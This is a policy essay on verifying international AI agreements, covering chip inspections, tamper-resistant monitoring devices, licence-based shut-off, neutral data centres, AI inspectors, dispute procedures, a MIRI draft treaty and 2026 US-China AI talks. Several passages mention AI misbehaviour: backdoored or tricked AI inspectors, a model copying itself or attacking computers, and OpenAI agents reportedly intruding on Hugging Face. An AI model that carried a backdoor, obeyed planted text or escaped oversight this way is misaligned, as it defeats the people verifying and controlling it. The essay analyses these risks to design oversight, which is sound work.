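In an AI data centre, the host could cover customers' names and turn off screens while inspectors counted chips in 20 of the 200 rooms. If the host had hidden undeclared chips in 20 rooms, inspectors choosing rooms at random would have about an 89% chance of finding some, but only a 10% chance if the chips were all in one room.

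Managed access therefore leaves inspectors somewhat less certain, and it suits chemistry better than computing. Inspectors can test a sample for a nerve agent, but a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers. The convention also gives the host up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits for chips in the meantime, but an operator could use that time to stop a job and delete its records. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the system has not been tested in its hardest case.

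### Monitoring devices with hidden functions

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors may need to leave meters and network taps in the building. These could contain the equivalent of the antennas in Iraq. A power meter might hide a radio that leaks the host's secrets, or a tap might shut down the network on a signal from abroad, perhaps disabling the whole data centre.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that all parties use the same published design, keep it as simple as possible and perhaps develop it together. The host could watch the devices being made, scan them on arrival and take a random sample apart. But sampling works only if the spy needs many rigged devices. Suppose a data centre receives 10,000 meters and its engineers dismantle 300. If 1% of the meters contain a hidden radio, the engineers have about a 95% chance of finding one. If the spy needs only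 one rigged meter and plants only one, the chance is 3%.

The host therefore also needs a protection that works even if it fails to detect a rigged device. The simplest is to let monitoring devices record data but not send messages or receive commands. They would have no internet connection, and the host would control what data left the building. A rival could not then easily use the devices to collect secrets or command thousands of them to fail at once.

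Someone would have to collect the recordings, which would delay detection. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips running at 40% of peak speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. If inspectors collected the recordings once a month, they might discover a forbidden run only after it had finished. Weekly visits would catch it about a quarter of the way through, but would require more inspectors.

A simple meter is much easier to examine than an AI chip, which nobody can fully inspect without destroying it. According to Harack and colleagues, engineers can reliably image older, single-layer chips, which are slow but adequate for many sensors. They say separate monitoring devices might be designed, built and deployed in as little as several months. New security features inside AI chips would take years to spread, because manufacturers would have to produce new chips and owners would have to replace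 their old ones. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The most precise monitoring with separate devices might require one for every chip, which means making and installing millions. One per rack would be cheaper, but small violations would be easier to miss. Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. That preparation includes developing private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware before they are needed for a treaty. Years before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was signed, engineers began developing the equipment for checking missiles as they left a Soviet factory.

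### Remote shut-off

Some proposals would also let the verification system stop a chip. The chip would run at full speed only while it had a valid licence, a signed digital permission that expired after a set time. This would help against hidden data centres, because undeclared chips would soon stop working properly even if nobody found them.

Whoever controlled the licences would also have power over a country's AI. A foreign government could withhold them to win an unrelated dispute, and a hacker could do the same for ransom. A software fault could stop chips that banks and hospitals depend on, much as the drone strikes in the Gulf interrupted banking. If the armed forces used those chips, a government might mistake the fault for the start of an attack.

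Suspicion of a hidden weak point can do damage even if none exists. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors or kill switches. A foreign customer cannot easily confirm such a denial, because nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip.

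*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any shut-off. The number of approvals required matters a lot. Suppose five organisations each hold a digital key, and each has an independent 2% chance of being unable to respond when a licence is due.

| Keys needed for a licence | Who can block it | Keys a thief needs to issue one | Chance that a renewal fails by accident |
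|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Only all five together | 1 | Almost none |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | 3 | About 1 in 13,000 |
| 5 of 5 | Any one | 5 | About 1 in 10 |

If all five keys were required, weekly renewals would fail about five times a year, and an enemy could stop the chips by bombing one office. Requiring only three keys would be much safer, but three allied keyholders could then shut down a rival or license their own forbidden work.

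The length of the licence is also a compromise. A state that abandoned the agreement just after renewing a 30-day licence could finish the 29-day run in the example. A seven-day licence would let it complete only about a quarter of the run, but would give the owner of an innocent data centre at most a week to correct a mistaken refusal.

States can avoid most of this danger if the host issues its own licences and the verifier only watches. Every licence would have to come from a few known chips whose communications the verifier monitored. The verifier would see whether the host had licensed more chips than it declared, but could not turn any off. The host would still need spare licensing chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the first ones. Without automatic enforcement, this arrangement is weaker against a state that openly breaks the agreement. But it still exposes secret violations,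 and rivals that fear each other's intentions are much more likely to accept it.

### Site data that help an attacker

The information inspectors need about where chips are and how a site works would also help anyone planning to destroy it. Declaring a large data centre's address adds little risk, because satellites can find it anyway. The sensitive details are those inside the site, such as which cables feed the cooling system, where the spare transformers are and when the guards change. For small military sites, the location may itself be secret.

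*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from military installations, so that inspectors of one do not learn about the other. This is the cheapest safeguard if planners adopt it from the start, but it does not help with data centres already on military bases. At those sites, managed access could let inspectors read the electrical plans in a supervised room without taking copies.

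For military chips, Harack and colleagues propose studying data centres built in shipping containers. Inspectors would check a container and its monitoring equipment, and the host would then move it to an undisclosed place. The other side would continue to receive evidence about the chips without knowing the location it would need to attack them. But it could no longer make surprise visits or compare the evidence with satellite images, so verification would depend entirely on the seals and the monitoring equipment. This large loss of certainty is probably worth accepting only for the small share of chips that a military insists on hiding.

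### A data centre that both sides trust

Some checks, such as testing whether a model can design a weapon, require the weights themselves. Harack and colleagues suggest running these checks in a neutral data centre, preferably in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both sides would inspect and guard the building, and normally nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. One side would bring its model and the other its tests, and only the results would come out.

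*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a way to divide control of the building. The verifier would supply and secure the computers so that the developer could not falsify the results. To keep secrets from leaking, the developer would control the space around the computers, search people on the way out and block stray radio signals, perhaps with a metal enclosure.

The building would be a very attractive target, because a successful intruder might steal several countries' models at once. The host country could also seize it. Both sides might therefore reserve the right to erase or even destroy the computers' memory without asking the other, which would protect their secrets but could interrupt an inspection at a crucial moment. Having several such sites in different countries would prevent any one host from threatening to close the only site. Harack and colleagues say that construction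 could begin immediately, but that the main technical obstacles are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Solving those problems would probably take longer than constructing the building.

Confidential computing features already built into some chips offer some of the same protection without a special building. The UK AI Security Institute has tried them in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. But the technology's security record is poor. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in confidential computing and related security technologies made by itself and its competitor AMD. Nvidia did not design the version on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Rival states would be wiser to use confidential computing inside a guarded building than in place of one.

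Cryptographic proofs can protect secrets better still. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the other side that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is right for narrow statements, such as which model produced an answer, though FlashProve shows how much chip time even those can take. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether most questions about AI rules can be put in this form. Nobody knows how to express "this model is not dangerous" as a statement that could be proved mathematically.

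### AI inspectors

An AI inspector might handle questions that need judgement. Inside the neutral data centre, it would read the developer's code, training records and internal messages, then report only whether the developer had followed the rule. Engineers would then erase its memory while both sides watched, which is impossible with a human inspector. It could also read far more than a team of people.

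Even a yes-or-no answer from an inspection reveals something, and the answers add up. Twenty well-chosen answers can identify one possibility among a million, and 256 can convey a typical encryption key. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the weights this way. But a few hundred answers could reveal the main features of a secret training method. The two sides would need to agree on the questions beforehand and limit their number.

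Deciding whose AI should do the inspecting is harder. A developer would worry that a rival's AI inspector had instructions to leak secrets through its verdicts or to make false accusations. The rival would worry that the developer had planted text in its own files to trick the inspector into approving them. The first worry is reasonable because, as the poisoning experiments described earlier show, a model can perform normally in tests and still contain a backdoor. Dong adds that from Beijing's perspective, an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. Washington would presumably have the same concern about a Chinese inspector.

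If the developer could examine the AI inspector's weights, it would worry less about a backdoor, but it could also practise on a copy until it found a way to pass the inspection. Keeping the weights secret would prevent this, but the developer would still fear a backdoor. As a compromise, the inspector could be a model that everyone can examine, while the rival keeps its test questions secret. That model would probably be weaker than the newest ones, and might miss a deception that one of them had helped to design.

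Alternatively, each side could bring its own inspector. If both approved, the result would be fairly convincing. If they disagreed and gave only their verdicts, nobody could tell which was wrong, and the accused developer could not answer a charge made without reasons, so somebody would have to look at the evidence.

Harack and colleagues suggest using human assessors, who would see only what the developer agreed to show them and report only a verdict. Because the assessors would remember what they saw, they might have to promise not to work for a government or an AI company for some years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in an isolated facility for years, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations. Microsoft and Huawei provide a milder precedent by letting government experts read their source code in supervised rooms. The companies accept the risk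 because they want to sell to those governments. A state would need a similarly good reason to let a rival's experts read the training records of its best model.

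## What should happen when a violation is suspected

Inspections, satellite images and informants will sometimes reveal what looks like a breach of an agreement. Governments then have to find out whether it is one and stop any dangerous work, without punishing a country that has kept the rules. They need to act before a cheating country can finish its training run, but haste makes them more likely to harm an innocent one. They should therefore start with steps that do little harm if the alarm is false, and require better evidence for harsher ones.

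### From a private question to a penalty

Suppose a satellite detects heat from a warehouse where the country has declared no AI chips. The heat is consistent with about 1,000 chips. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 of the chips in the earlier examples could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any run above that size.

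The table shows one way to respond. The deadlines for the private query and the inspection come from their draft, and the others are illustrative.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | Time | How an innocent country clears itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | The country that noticed | One unexplained alarm | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | Gives an explanation that the other side can check |
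| Data request | The treaty body | An explanation that leaves a gap | 3 days | Produces records that agree with independent sources |
| Short-notice inspection | A council of member states | Credible information that the records do not settle | Access within 24 hours | Shows inspectors what is in the building |
| Technical finding | The inspectors | Measurements and records from the site | 7 days | Replies to a draft and has its own engineers repeat the tests |
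| Temporary halt | The head of the treaty body, then the council | Two independent alarms, or a refused inspection | Starts within hours, ends after 10 days unless the council extends it | Restarts the work and receives compensation |
| Penalty | The council | A confirmed finding | Weeks | Appeals to people who took no part in the first decision |
| Force | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Can open the site beforehand, but has no remedy afterwards |

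The country that spotted the heat should ask about it privately. A public accusation would make it harder for either government to back down, and might reveal how good the satellite is. The other government may have a simple explanation, such as that the building is a cold store, and can send photographs and an electricity contract. The first country should then check that explanation against evidence it obtained elsewhere, such as customs records for refrigeration equipment.

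Sending a query also warns a guilty government, which could use the five days to delete logs or move chips. The query should therefore include a demand to preserve all records, and satellite monitoring of the building should continue. Destroying records after receiving this demand should count as a serious violation in itself. Otherwise, a guilty government's best option would be to delete everything and accept a small penalty for poor record-keeping.

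If the answer leaves something unexplained, the treaty body can ask for purchase records, electricity bills and staff lists. At a declared data centre, it could also ask for the traffic data and check them against the hashes. An undeclared warehouse has no hashes, so the power company's records are better evidence than the owner's.

An inspection of the warehouse should settle the matter quickly, since it contains either freezers or servers. A declared data centre is harder, because inspectors have to establish what the chips were used for. They should report technical findings, such as the presence of 1,000 undeclared chips, and leave governments to judge intentions, such as whether somebody hid the chips or forgot to list them. Inspectors should also be free to report that they could not decide, because having to choose between guilt and innocence would lead them to give a confident verdict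 on weak evidence.

An innocent country should get a written statement that inspectors found no violation, and everyone who heard the accusation should receive a copy. The Chemical Weapons Convention discourages frivolous accusations by letting its Executive Council consider whether a state that abused its right to request inspections should pay some of the cost.

The first four steps could take 16 days, more than half the time the warehouse needs for a forbidden run, so a temporary halt should sometimes come before the technical finding. A halt is also fairly cheap. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, ten days would cost about $480,000 for 1,000 chips and $48 million for 100,000. Since most single alarms are likely to be false, the treaty body should order a halt only after a second, independent alarm or a refusal to admit inspectors. It should compensate the owner if the suspicion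 turns out to be wrong.

Penalties should depend on the size of the violation and the intention behind it. A company that misreported 50 chips might have to accept more frequent inspections, while a government that ran a secret data centre might lose the chips in it. The council should start with penalties it can reverse, such as extra monitoring, because new evidence may still clear the accused.

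### How to stop a run without losing the evidence

Cutting the power is a bad way to halt a suspicious training run. It may destroy the records that would show what the run was for, and it may switch off the monitoring while copies of the model keep working elsewhere. METR could count the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July 2026 only because records of them survived.

Engineers should first cut off the model's access to outside networks and tools, while the monitoring systems keep running on a separate power supply. They can then let the current training step finish and save a checkpoint. The checkpoint must include the optimiser state (the running averages that guide each change to the weights), the position in the training data and the random seeds, so that the run can be repeated. For a model with a trillion weights, the checkpoint might be 14 terabytes, which would take less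 than three minutes to save at 100 gigabytes a second.

The operator gives the inspectors hashes of the checkpoint, code and logs, and keeps the files in storage that both sides have sealed. This lets the inspectors detect any later change without obtaining the weights. The chips can then go idle, while power meters and network taps keep running to confirm that nobody restarts them. If the inquiry clears the operator, both sides check the hashes and the run continues from where it stopped, so the operator loses time but no completed work.

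If a model seems to be copying itself or attacking other computers, engineers should cut its outside connections immediately, even if this loses some of the evidence. Logs on a separate machine that the model cannot reach would still record what happened up to that point. In less urgent cases, engineers should halt only the suspected job, because the same data centre may also serve hospitals and banks.

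### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and allow groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities. A Coalition Technical Body would handle the monitoring. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would make the main decisions.

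The two countries would also run their own verification through their intelligence agencies, and the technical body would pass them everything it received. Neither would then have to trust the treaty body's analysis. Other members might object that their confidential records would go straight to the two strongest AI powers.

A country with a concern would notify the suspected country, the Council and the head of the technical body. The suspected country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because AI advances faster, and they say even five days may be too long. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the Council could call an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch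 the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors.

These deadlines would be short enough for the 1,000-chip warehouse but not for a large data centre. A cluster of 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, long before anyone had to acknowledge a complaint. The draft deals with this by keeping large sites under continuous monitoring, so the dispute procedure would matter most for small hidden sites and for disagreements about what the monitors had recorded.

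Requiring the Council's consensus for an inspection is a serious weakness, because while the United States and China are the only members, each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The MIRI draft could adopt a similar rule by letting each side demand a fixed number of inspections that the other could not block. It already suggests at most 20 inspections a year in any one country.

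If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks on AI projects to military strikes on data centres. A country could take such action on "credible evidence" that someone was developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or was about to. It could act only as a last resort, and would have to keep the action proportionate, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat ended. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

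A single government could decide to launch an air strike without the Council's permission, since the Council would review the attack only afterwards. This would make an air strike, the most dangerous step, procedurally easier than an inspection, one of the safest, which would require both great powers to agree.

The draft treaty also makes it hard to leave. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its AI chips during that time. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, it could still be attacked. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to accept such a treaty, and propose starting with measures such as greater transparency and building up to it.

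### How much doubt governments accepted in 1963

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered no more than three, because it considered inspectors potential spies.

Suppose seismometers recorded 100 ambiguous tremors in a year, ten of which were secret tests. Seven random inspections would have a 53% chance of finding at least one test, and three would have a 27% chance. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would be 7% and 3%. The larger quota would have helped catch a series of tests, but neither quota would reliably have caught an isolated test.

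In August 1963 the two governments avoided the dispute by signing a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations without entering the other's territory. President Kennedy accepted that secret violations were possible, but argued that the Soviet Union would gain little from them. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, later applied a similar standard, under which verification is good enough if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

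Governments negotiating over AI could likewise begin with what they can check, such as very large training runs. They should expect the forbidden work to move to whatever the treaty still allows. Nuclear testing moved underground after 1963, and both superpowers carried out most of their tests after that year. In AI, the equivalent might be heavier use of post-training or more research into efficient algorithms.

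The comparison fails if one violation could be decisive. One more bomb test would not have changed the balance between two countries that had already carried out hundreds, but some researchers fear that a single training run could produce a system nobody can control. Governments that believe this will accept much less uncertainty than Kennedy did, while those that expect the danger to grow gradually can follow his example more closely.

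### Agreeing not to blind each other

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 relied on national technical means, mainly satellites, to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other side's monitoring and not to use concealment to defeat it. Scher and colleagues copy both promises into their draft. The ban on concealment is especially useful for AI, because a government that hid a data centre's cooling equipment would be breaking the treaty even if nobody could prove what the chips were doing.

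A dispute can continue for years after a clear finding, as one did under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 1983 American satellites revealed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space. It did not admit the violation or agree to dismantle the radar until 1989. Neither side used force, and the treaty survived until the United States withdrew in 2002.

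Six years was tolerable because the radar was unfinished and everyone could watch it. A suspicious training run may be over in weeks, and satellites cannot see the resulting model. The promise not to interfere with monitoring is also harder to apply to hacking, because a hacker can damage the system being monitored and a satellite cannot. An AI agreement should therefore protect satellites and other remote sensors but not intrusion into computers, since a government that finds a hacker in its training cluster must be free to remove them.

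### A procedure for dangerous encounters

American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other in the 1960s, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 forbade simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required advance notice of dangerous exercises, and set up a direct exchange of information between the navies. Officers also met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit the size of either navy, so it needed no inspectors. It showed that rivals can make accidents less dangerous before they agree on anything larger.

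An AI version might forbid hacking exercises against the power and cooling systems of each other's data centres. It might also require developers to give the agents they test a mark that victims could recognise and a phone number they could call. Specialists from both countries could meet regularly to review incidents.

Navies had an advantage that AI developers lack, because a captain can see which country an approaching ship belongs to, and the ship has a commander who follows orders. An AI agent has no visible nationality, may belong to a private company, and may be doing something that nobody ordered. An attacker could also forge the identifying mark to blame somebody else, so the mark would have to include a digital signature.

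A communication channel is useless if nobody answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreement should require each side to acknowledge a message within hours, even if it cannot yet say more.

### Referral by nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency separates technical findings from decisions about punishment. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can find a state in non-compliance and refer the case to the UN Security Council. This means inspectors don't have to decide whether a violation justifies sanctions or war, and the accused state has several opportunities to reply.

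It can take years, however. An opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, but the board did not refer Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. In that time, a developer could have completed the 145-day training run from the earlier example about ten times.

A referral may also drive a country out of the system. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of North Korea after its measurements and American intelligence suggested undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision but left in 2003, and tested a bomb three years later. Scher and colleagues note that UN sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

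The comparison with AI is weakest in two places. Nuclear inspectors can often measure traces of material long after the work has ended, while a developer can delete a training run's records in minutes. And the United States and China, the two countries most likely to be referred to the Security Council over AI, can both veto its actions. An AI agreement would need penalties that take effect without the Council's approval, such as an automatic loss of access to new chips.

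### Should an agreement authorise force?

Scher and colleagues argue that verification can reveal secret violations but cannot stop a country that breaks the rules openly. Sanctions may not deter a leader who believes that superintelligence will bring enormous power or wealth. If everyone knows that the other members will do nothing beyond sanctions, the country can estimate the harm in advance and decide to accept it. Scher and colleagues also argue that an explicit threat of force is clearer than an implicit one, and lets the treaty limit how members use force. States can attack each other's data centres without a treaty, and they have not agreed on when such an attack would be excessive.

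This is a good case for discussing force in advance, but a weaker one for the draft's permission to use it. Each government would judge for itself whether the evidence was credible, and could attack before anyone had begun forbidden work if it thought that work was imminent. These are the judgements that states are most likely to get wrong. The members would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but a nuclear power that had just lost a data centre would probably not regard the attack as justified. The draft bases the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", but many lawyers would deny that training a model is an armed attack.

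Using force can also end the inspections that might have made it unnecessary. On June 12, 2025, the atomic energy agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes as a precedent for Protective Actions. The strikes damaged several important sites but left outsiders knowing less about Iran's most dangerous material. A strike on a data centre could have a similar effect if inspections ended and surviving copies of the weights could not be traced.

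A treaty could reduce this danger by forbidding force against any country that admits inspectors and halts the suspected work. An innocent government could then protect itself by complying, and an attacker would have to show that the government had refused. The rule would not help if a project could become uncontrollable within the 24 hours before inspectors arrived, but an attacker would also have little chance of finding the right building and destroying every copy of the system in that time.

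If the United States or China concludes that the other is violating the limits, its realistic last resort is to stop observing them too. The United States did this in 2019 when it left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations. This penalty is credible because the injured side can apply it alone and without an attack. But it also restarts the race, so governments should apply it in stages, for example by resuming one kind of training at a time while talks continue. The threat of force is more credible against weaker countries, but they will notice that the treaty exposes them to attacks the great powers are unlikely to suffer.

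### Joint shut-off arrangements

Two governments could agree on a way to stop chips without bombing them. Scher and colleagues mention several options but leave them out of the treaty text. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's monitored chips. New chips could need licences from several countries, as in the scheme described earlier. Or the two countries could put their most important data centres in a third country, where others could seize them if a member left the agreement.

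Who holds the switch matters more than how it works.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each side can disable the other's chips | One government | It can use the switch as blackmail or in a surprise attack |
| A stop needs both sides' consent | Both together | A cheat can veto its own shutdown |
| Continued operation needs both sides' consent | Either, by refusing | It can withhold approval in an unrelated dispute |
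| A third country can seize the data centre | The host | The host may favour one side or want the chips itself |

A switch that permanently disables chips is particularly dangerous. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion. If two countries each held such a switch over the other's chips, both would fear a new kind of surprise attack, and either might use its switch first to avoid losing all its chips at once.

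A temporary switch would be safer. Each government could stop a named site for ten days, a limited number of times a year, but would have to idle the same number of its own chips for as long. A false accusation would therefore deprive the accuser of as much computing as the accused. Inspectors would use the ten days to examine the site, and any longer halt would need the consent of both governments or a ruling by a panel they had chosen beforehand. A government could still rip out the switch, but this would take time and be visible to the other side's monitors, so the other side would have some warning.

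The switch should trigger the orderly halt described earlier, with a saved checkpoint and working monitors, instead of simply cutting the power. Engineers from both countries should test it regularly on chips that aren't running important work. An untested switch may fail in a crisis or stop far more than intended.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to arrange something like the private query, though they are far from giving each other a switch. Negotiators led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about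 AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the official American and Chinese texts, which are almost identical. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference is harmless in an announcement but could cause trouble in a treaty, because in technical writing "superintelligence" usually means something far beyond today's systems.

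On November 10 Bessent said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would follow a warning. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack.

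The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings. OpenAI could not have warned anyone about the attack on Hugging Face while it did not know that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been able to ask whether the intruder belonged to an American laboratory, OpenAI might have looked sooner. A standard message could state which systems the agents had reached, when the activity began and whether it was continuing, without revealing how the model worked.

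Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks from AI and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

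The next round of the dialogue was due by the end of November. According to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, both sides confirmed it for November 27. Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Public reporting does not make clear whether the round took place as planned or what it achieved.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the governments use later rounds of talks to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Common duties to test models and keep the results would also give each side records to ask for when something went wrong.

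Other developments make a stronger agreement unlikely soon. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. At the summit of Pacific economies in the same city, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen talks were friendly but produced no major breakthrough. The leaders will have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

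David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, objects that AI commitments cannot be verified. He has a point about the understanding on military decisions, because no foreign inspector could establish whether an officer had really considered a machine's recommendation or just pressed a button. The objection is much weaker against a limit on large training runs. Inspectors could already count declared chips and confirm that some were off, although hidden sites would remain a problem. Amodo concludes from the same difficulty that the two countries need verification tools before they can slow AI development together.

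Governments have also signed useful agreements that they could not verify completely, such as the 1963 test ban. The incident channel needs even less verification. If China warns the United States that an escaped agent is inside an American power company's network, the company can look for it. Neither country can be sure that the other will report every incident, but each can check the warnings it receives.
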